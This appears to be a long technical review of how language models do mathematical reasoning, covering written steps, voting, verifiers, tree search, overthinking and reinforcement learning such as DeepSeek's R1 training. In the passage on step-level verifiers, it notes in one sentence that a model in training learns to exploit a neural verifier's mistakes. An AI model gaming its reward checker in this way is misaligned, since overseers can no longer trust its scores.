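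Switching the planning heads off provides stronger evidence of what they do. With all 297 off, the model solved only 2% of the ordinary problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% when 297 random heads from other layers were off. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a 42-mile city, so covering the whole city takes 14 × 398 = 5,572 minutes. The model chose the right method but answered 5,570 with the random heads off, and answered 398 with the planning heads off. Two people who did not know which heads were off classified a sample of the failures, attributing 91% to planning errors when the planning heads were off and 10% when the random heads were off.

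### Pattern matching and calculation

Llama-3.3-70B discards the names and objects in a problem and forms a plan before filling in the numbers, which a system that matched surface wording would not need to do. It fails on NoOp problems because the plan includes an operation that doesn't belong there. These failures can evidently come from an orderly sequence of abstract steps, though Mirzadeh and colleagues took them as a sign that models match patterns and do not reason.

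The addition studies also make the contrast harder to maintain because each neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe matches a pattern, but together the neurons calculate. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised table of sums. A collection of rules has a narrower range than an algorithm. Carrying digits works for numbers of any length, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the millions.

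The rules also apply when the same calculation is presented in different ways. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found a compact set of neurons that three Llama-3 models used for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. Because the successful run used the same numbers, the copied activity probably contained much of the answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the formats share neurons than it is for any explanation of why the model failed in one of them.

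These findings also complicate the comparison between a forward pass and System 1. A forward pass is automatic, as Evans and Stanovich's definition of System 1 requires, but in Llama-3.3-70B it includes several stages that depend on one another. Calling it "intuition" would be misleading if the word suggests a single association between a question and an answer.

### Results from small and older models

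Many of these measurements come from models that were small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the multiplication models had two layers. Bai and colleagues found that 12 layers do no better than two, but they also cite a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication after extra training, so their finding does not rule out that size can help.

Periodic representations of numbers seem to be the finding that carries over best to other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that they are universal across language models. In models trained on addition from scratch, however, whether they appeared depended on how the numbers were split into tokens. The models in the two main addition studies used a single token for each number. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might work differently, since the methods people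 use also depend on separating the digits.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would be expected if the model kept the dial for 2 but lost finer information. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, newer small models from other families, were at chance, possibly because they got so few products right. An explanation of how one model fails at multiplication may therefore not apply to another of similar size.

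For word problems, Qu and Gomes found the four stages in the same order in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B, but the schema stage took up about a quarter of Gemma's layers and nearly half of Qwen's. Relative to a random-head baseline, rescaling heads corrected fewer NoOp failures in both models than in Llama.

The gap in the evidence is larger for reasoning models, because they spread their work over thousands of written tokens. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of only tens of words.

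## Trials of written steps, repeated sampling and search

Under the weak reading of the System 1 account, early language models had an adequate network and only needed to do more computation with it. The most direct test is to keep the weights fixed and use more computation when the model answers. A model can write out its steps, answer the same question many times, or explore several lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. All three methods raised scores in mathematics, but the second and third work well only if there is a reliable way to identify a good answer.

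### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, give clear evidence that written steps help more with mathematics than with language. They reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Written steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. The average score across these three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9 with written steps, while the average across all other categories rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

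Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but helped little or not at all on questions about common sense or the meaning of a passage. One such question asks where along a river an upright cup would fill with water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and reaching it doesn't require keeping track of intermediate results.

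Sprague and colleagues compared questions within MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. As much as 95% of the gain from written steps came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, but no other feature they examined predicted when steps would help with the remaining questions.

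"To CoT or not to CoT?" also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. The models first turned each GSM8K problem into a short Python program and each logic problem into formulas. They then answered at once, worked through the plan in writing, or had a Python interpreter or automated theorem prover execute it. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from written steps, and working through it accounted for much more. Execution by the external program worked better still in most cases. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly because a single forward pass is bad at executing a calculation, which is consistent with the theory of fixed-depth networks.

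The models in those trials wrote steps because they were prompted to. Reasoning models have shown gains on a wider range of tasks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models had an advantage on all eight kinds of task tested, including calendar planning and navigation. Most of those tasks still involve keeping track of many explicit constraints, so the results do not contradict the earlier pattern.

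### Majority voting

The simplest use of repeated sampling is a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 40 chains of thought for each GSM8K problem, drawing tokens at random, and took the most common final answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with one chain to 74.4%. The method needed no extra training, but it worked best on models that were already fairly capable. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

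Voting works when wrong attempts give different answers, because correct attempts all give the same one. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a model can subtract 3 and then 4 from 16, or add 3 and 4 and subtract 7. Both methods leave 9 eggs, which sell for 18 dollars. Mistral 7B's four wrong answers to that problem were all different (24, 12, 5 and 720), so one more correct attempt would have won the vote.

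If mistakes agree, as they did at some steps of Checker Jumping, voting can make matters worse. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts is right, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample is right with probability p = 0.4, the chance that at least one of k = 5 independent samples is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Choosing the most common answer succeeds less often. If all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer needs at least three of the five votes, which it gets 32% of the time. If all the wrong answers differ, it needs only two, which it gets 66% of the time.

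| Attempts | At least one is right | Right answer wins if wrong answers agree | Right answer wins if wrong answers all differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 32% | 66% |
| 41 | over 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% |

With enough attempts, a vote returns the model's most common answer. A verifier, a program or trained model that judges answers, could pick out the right answer even if it is in the minority. With a perfect verifier, the whole system would be 92% accurate, because the model writes a correct answer at least once for 92% of the problems.

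The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves four problems in ten and never solves the others also has an average accuracy of 40%, but its pass@5 is still 40%. Repeated sampling can only find solutions that the model is reasonably likely to produce.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that chain of thought, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with an unweighted count. The model could often produce a correct solution, but it assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so the weighting did little to separate them.

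### Verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues used a second network, called a verifier, to judge solutions. They first trained a GPT-3 model to write solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was correct. They trained the verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy on GSM8K about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Wang and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 35% when it was only trained on solutions and 55% with a verifier of the same size.

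The solution-writing models could already use a calculator, so correcting arithmetic cannot explain most of that gain. With the six-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions increased to 400 and then began to fall. A larger sample contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. A large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than a small solution-writing model with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse cues.

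A verifier can score a solution once it is complete or while it is being written. In the attempt at the duck problem that ended in 24, Mistral correctly worked out in the first step that 9 eggs were left, then went wrong. A score for the whole solution can only mark it as bad, whereas scores for each step could show that the first is worth keeping. Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that made one prediction at the end with one that made a prediction after every token. The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up more accurate. The other soon began to overfit, perhaps because it was memorising final answers instead of judging the reasoning.

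Both kinds learned from final answers alone, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning, counted as correct. Judging each step directly would avoid this, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, tried it and gave up, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's decisions, lists the reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate steps are hard to check, and a model in training learns to exploit the mistakes of a verifier that is itself a neural network.

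#### How far a perfect verifier would go

Balachandran and colleagues used known answers to calculate what a perfect verifier would achieve with five attempts per question. One of their tasks was 3SAT, which requires finding true and false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Solutions are easy to check but can be very hard to find. GPT-4o solved 13.0% of these problems on an average attempt and 35.1% in at least one of five. The reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96.1%, so even perfect selection from GPT-4o's five attempts would have closed only about a quarter of the gap.

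On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o rose from 48.1% to 74.2%, close to o3-mini's average of 77.7%. Balachandran and colleagues take this as a sign that an ordinary model with a good verifier could nearly match a reasoning model. But each question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. The 3SAT result is better evidence because a random guess is very unlikely to solve the problem.

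With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o's success rate on easy versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, rose from 42% to 95%. On hard versions it did not improve significantly. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

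### Tree search

Voting and ranking apply only to complete solutions, so the model finishes each solution even if its first step cannot lead to the correct answer. Tree search scores partial solutions and uses the scores to choose which to continue. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented tree search as a way of adding System 2 to a model that otherwise chose tokens one after another.

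The main test in "Tree of Thoughts" was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model first proposes several possible moves. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 10 + 13 = 23, which leaves 4, 9 and 23, and these cannot make 24. The model then scores each remaining set of numbers by how likely it is to lead to 24. The search keeps the five best sets, and the model proposes further moves from each. From 4, 4 and 10, for example, the move 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

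GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with a single chain of thought and 9% with a vote among 100 chains. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of cases, so checking each chain's answer, which any calculator can do in this game, would have raised the score from 9% to 49%. The tree search reached 74% by abandoning bad beginnings early, but it required many calls to the model. It visited about 70 sets of numbers per puzzle and made four calls for each, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which comes to about 280 calls per puzzle.

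Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the program AlphaGo play Go, adds a way of learning from the outcome of each line it tries. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe four stages. The search selects a promising path through the existing tree, expands it with a new step, and estimates the outcome, for instance by continuing to a final answer. It then backs up the result, updating the value of every step on that path. To select the next step, it compares the branches by this score:

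score = Q + c × √(log(N + 1) / n)

Q is the branch's average result so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached the point where the branches divide, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. (A tiny constant added to n prevents division by zero.)

Suppose branch A has led to a correct answer in six of eight tries and branch B in one of two, and c is 1. A scores 0.75 + 0.55 = 1.30 and B scores 0.50 + 1.10 = 1.60, so the search tries B, although A has done better so far. If that try fails, the back-up lowers B's average to 0.33 and its score to 1.24. A's score rises to 1.31, so the search returns to A.

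### One long chain or many short ones

Separate samples cannot build on one another, whereas later steps in a long chain can use all the earlier ones. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make a very large difference on a task where the model is given a list of links between points and must determine which of two targets is connected to a starting point.

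They proved that a transformer can solve the task with one chain whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points. If each chain has a fixed length, a majority vote does little better than a coin toss, even when the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the number of points. The proof assumes an unproved but widely believed conjecture about TC⁰. Circuits in TC⁰ include majority gates, which can count the votes, so a system that votes over many short chains stays within that class.

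A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose the points form two separate paths of 100 links each, and each reasoning step can look up one point's neighbours. A chain of 99 look-ups can always follow the path to its end, but a chain of 49 or fewer can never connect the starting point to either target, so it is right exactly half the time. Taking a majority vote over many of these short chains does not help, because each is as likely to be wrong as right.

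The exponential gap appears on paths with junctions, where some branches are long detours or dead ends. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers to write only the shortest route. These models could not look far enough ahead to choose the right branch, so they succeeded about as often as random choice would, with probability 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹) for d junctions. For three junctions that is 1 in 48, so about 33 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. For five it is 1 in 768, which raises the number of attempts to about 532. A model of the same size that had learned to explore a branch, back out and try another solved the five-junction problems in a single chain with perfect accuracy.

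Three larger reasoning models, with about 32 billion parameters, needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than guessing on a similar task. Sampling several chains helped little until the chains passed that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues chose graphs on which short chains should fail, so the result does not show that long chains are always better. They expect the best mix of longer chains and more samples to depend on the problem.

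Balachandran and colleagues found that GPT-4o gained more on the AIME from separate attempts than from successive ones. For each successive attempt, the model wrote a new answer after receiving criticism from the same model, which had seen the correct solution. GPT-4o may have been poor at finding flaws in its own mathematics even with that help. This result does not conflict with the finding on single long chains, which are a different procedure.

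### Diminishing returns and overthinking

Accuracy rises as chains of reasoning get longer, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 37.8% of 60 AIME problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000, 50.2% with 6,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on a harder version of MMLU, interrupting its reasoning at set points and making it answer. It was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% when allowed to finish.

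The gain depended on what the steps contained. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with an equally long passage about another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points. They also found that comparisons at a fixed length can mislead. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate when they finished reasoning at low or medium effort than when the researchers interrupted high-effort reasoning at the same length. The interruption explains most of this gap, since high effort could reach higher accuracy when the model had time to finish.

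More reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) tested five reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using a method that can make a model continue after it would have stopped. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such losses begin by cutting each chain of reasoning after every step, making the model answer, and noting when it first answered correctly. Some chains reached the correct answer but ended with a wrong one, which they call harmful overthinking. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average across five models that reason about images and text.

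This figure exaggerates what better stopping could achieve. Every cut gives the model another chance to answer, and only someone who already has the solution can stop at the first correct answer, so the method is close to pass@k with a perfect verifier. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the whole explanation, because the losses were more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is easier. They also found that ordinary early stopping made chains much shorter but did not prevent harmful overthinking. A model that cannot recognize its correct answers has trouble both choosing among its answers and stopping at the right time.

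### Why explicit tree search lost ground

A single long chain of reasoning can include the useful parts of a search. A model can try an approach, write that it fails and return to an earlier idea, as Mirtaheri and colleagues' small models did. No outside program has to divide the reasoning into steps or score them, and later attempts can draw on earlier failures. Reinforcement learning then made such chains common.

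Tree search also suited language less well than board games. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives two reasons why DeepSeek abandoned it for R1. First, text allows exponentially more continuations than chess, and limiting how many the search explores at each point can leave it stuck in a poor line of reasoning. Second, the search depends on a model that judges partial solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to train.

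Judging a partial solution by finishing it many times needs no trained judge but is expensive. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a single search tree for one mathematics problem used up to 20 million tokens, at a cost of about $100. The search often backtracked from steps with the highest possible score, probably because the formula for choosing branches favors less-explored ones. The researchers had not tuned the search much, so a better-tuned version might have been cheaper.

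Search can also run out of tokens before it finishes a solution. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested two search methods on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. With the larger model and 3,000 tokens per problem, a form of Monte Carlo tree search finished no solutions for 74% of a set of MATH problems. With 10,000 tokens, it still finished none for 31%. The other method saved tokens by merging branches that looked similar. It found answers sooner, but because merging permanently discarded the alternatives, it used only about 2,000 tokens however large the budget was.

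Yet a search that doesn't merge equivalent branches can count a new wording as a new idea. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two branches make the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, while a third uses a different identity. The search had tried the first branch eight times and the others once each, so it gave the second and third equal credit for novelty, though only the third was a different idea. In theory, if every inferior idea appears in m wordings, the search eventually wastes about m times as much effort on them. Their method instead estimates how familiar a line of reasoning is from the model's internal activity. In models already trained with this method, using it at answer time in place of ordinary counts of how often each branch was tried raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 3.79 points for one model and 2.71 for another.

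Tree search has done better on short puzzles with clear rules. In *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024), it helped a Llama model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion in the easier setting of a block-stacking task. The advantage shrank as solutions grew longer, especially beyond six steps.

Search is also still used in training, where a single compute-heavy search can produce examples with a lasting effect on the model. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes several projects that use tree search to build long chains of reasoning as training data. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses search during reinforcement learning, with up to 256 tokens per step and a limit of about 64 steps. But Zhang and colleagues note that training with tree search has often brought only modest gains over sampling groups of complete answers.

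Formal proof suits tree search better, because Lean can check every step and show exactly what remains to be proved. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean.

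## Trials of reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Voting and search don't change the network, so a model has to repeat the effort on every new question. Developers can also use a program that checks answers to train the network, rewarding it whenever its final answer is right. This is the main way they make reasoning models. Because this training changes the objective but not the architecture, it tests the strong reading's two complaints separately.

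### From STaR to o1

An early version appeared in "STaR" (2022), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote two years before "Quiet-STaR". The model writes out steps and an answer for each of a large set of questions with known answers. A program keeps only the solutions that end in the right answer, and the researchers train the model on those and repeat the process. When the model fails a question, they give it the answer as a hint and ask for steps that lead there. The program would discard an attempt at the duck problem that ended in 24, and the model would try again with the correct answer, 18, as a hint.

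The method needs only a few human-written worked solutions, but the model must have some ability to begin with. GPT-2 was too weak to improve in this way even at arithmetic. The filter also works badly on yes-or-no questions, because half of all random guesses pass regardless of the reasoning that came before them. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the method often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

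OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and said little about the model's training beyond the use of reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, groups o1 with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. It attributes the rise of such training partly to how many reasoning tasks a computer can check, whether by comparing a number with the known answer, running a program against tests or verifying a proof.

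### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions beforehand. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate marked sections. A program rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, and the quality of the reasoning did not count toward the reward.

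The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Leaving aside the reward for formatting, each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its relative reward is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A right answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

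| Right answers out of eight | Relative reward of a right answer | Relative reward of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training then makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's relative reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

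GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it would penalise even the correct first step of a wrong attempt such as Mistral's answer of 24. Over many groups, these errors should largely cancel out, because correct steps occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the majority vote among its answers was used. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

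The model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check and restart its work. In one solution, it squared √(a − √(a + x)) = x twice, reached an equation in x⁴, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek tracked ten words of this kind, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

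These counts are only rough evidence of better checking. Longer answers contain more of most words, and a model can write "let me check" without finding an error. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, which may explain some of the late increase. The gain in accuracy is harder to dismiss, and no outside program controlled when the model went back over its work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand conversational examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were correct solutions by an earlier version, much as in STaR, and then applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3. DeepSeek put the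 cost of this training at $294,000, not counting the base model.

These results count against the strong reading's claim about architecture, since R1-Zero is a transformer that writes one token after another, like its base model. They seem to support its claim about the objective, but if the base model could already solve the same problems occasionally, it had learned more from next-token prediction than its scores showed.

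### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

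Both can happen at once. Suppose training raises the chance of solving problem A from 20% to 90% but lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2% to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves A and has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

In one training run, average accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, which other researchers call sharpening, but does not give it new ways of reasoning.

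Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems with a success rate below 5%. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 it answered. On the AIME, it did so in five of six clear cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing is not the main explanation.

Yue and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions high average probabilities per token, and took this to mean that it could easily have written them. But they used only two problems, and the average can be high even when a crucial step is very unlikely. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single crucial token with a probability of one in a thousand makes the whole solution a thousand times less likely than if that token had been certain, but changes perplexity, the measure they used, by less than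 1%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a model learns so little from the hardest problems. If every answer in a group is wrong, every relative reward is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts in a group 72% of the time. Training on easier questions still changes the network, and can make the rare correct solution even less likely.

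Results from 2026 have mostly confirmed the pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a single attempt by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts at each. But it was right on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

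#### Finishing, reliability and reach

A single attempt also has a token limit, and a model that runs out of tokens scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, therefore divided the gains of 20 published models into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Yang calls the third part reach, and subtracts from it the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model failed.

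With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens to finish, training mainly made their finished answers more reliable. Reach, meaning the ability to solve problems that the starting models could not, never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as such after Yang sampled again or read the solutions.

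All 20 models were built on models that already wrote long chains of thought, many of which had been trained on the output of a stronger model such as R1. Yang's results therefore describe what further training adds to a reasoning model. They are not evidence about how much R1-Zero gained over an ordinary base model.

### The case for new abilities

Whether a base model "could already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model assigns almost any text a probability above zero, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success. If training raises that rate to one in two, the model has, for practical purposes, gained an ability.

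Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in a 2025 paper, *ProRL*, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after many attempts. Yang found that a later version of the Nvidia model solved few problems that its starting model could not, though that starting model had already learned to write long chains of thought.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for new procedures in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because they knew everything their model had been trained on. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". This initial training covered only single replacements. They then used reinforcement learning to reward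 the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the ordinary method on the harder problems.

At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16 attempts. The trained model had learned shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a". The researchers could check every step against the rules, and they found that the model increasingly used valid shortcuts and reused ones it had discovered earlier in training.

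They also trained a copy of the model only on its own successful attempts, as STaR does. This copy improved faster at first but soon stalled. When a successful attempt contained an invalid step, the copy learned that step too. GRPO also learns from failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

A similar experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. Given 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used a simplification that its training had never shown or required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

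In both experiments, however, the problems were hard because of a token limit. The starting models could often carry out the ordinary steps, and with more tokens they might have solved many of the same problems. The shortcuts are new procedures for doing the same work faster, so the result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can find an idea that a model lacks.

Other studies suggest that what a model practises matters a great deal. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two mathematical skills separately became good at each but usually failed problems that required both, and their scores remained near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks taught models to combine skills and also improved the separate skills. In *Atomic Skills are the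 Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model learned the basic skills first and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on one test of new combinations, compared with 10.5% when it imitated worked examples of combined tasks instead.

The strategies a model already has also matter. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that had learned to reason only forwards from the facts or only backwards from the goal. Reinforcement learning extended either method to longer problems, but accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. Models that had learned both did better, because training taught them which to use.

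When a model can't find an idea itself, a stronger model can supply it. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so imitation had widened the range of problems it could solve. Cai and colleagues used far fewer examples. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The stronger model contributed to these gains, so they are not evidence that a model can extend its abilities alone.

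Sharpening partly fits the weak reading, because the base network already contained much of what it needed. But the base models in these comparisons could also write out their steps, and still failed on most attempts. More steps were not enough until training had made good steps common, which supports the strong reading's criticism of the objective. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show how much the far larger training runs behind recent mathematical discoveries have added.

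### Turning slow answers into fast ones

With enough practice, people can answer 7 × 8 without deliberating. A model can do something similar if it first solves problems in writing and then trains on the answers without the steps. *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites several projects of this kind. Bai and colleagues clearly succeeded with a multiplication model, which they trained by gradually deleting its written steps.

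The fixed number of layers limits how many steps a model can learn to do without writing them out. Four-digit multiplication is within that limit, but an ever longer list of shuffles probably is not. Better training can replace written steps for problems within the limit, but longer problems still need them, as the weak reading holds. Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts are a compromise, in which the model still writes out its work but combines several of the old steps into each new one.

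### Training for either style

Ziabari and colleagues tried to make models think either intuitively or deliberately. With GPT-4o and a group of cognitive scientists, they wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer of about the same length. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to prefer either the intuitive or the deliberate answers. The table gives some of Llama's results as percentages of correct answers. The first three tests cover arithmetic and the last covers common sense.

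| Test | Original | Intuitive version | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 82.5 | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq | 90.7 | 77.2 | 94.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.4 |
| StrategyQA | 67.6 | 68.2 | 60.9 |

The deliberate version did better at arithmetic and worse at common sense, but it gained less than a point on GSM8K, the hardest of these arithmetic tests. In Stanovich's terms, training on style evidently had more effect on the disposition to deliberate than on the ability. Mixing the two kinds of answer in different proportions changed accuracy gradually, with no sudden switch between two systems.

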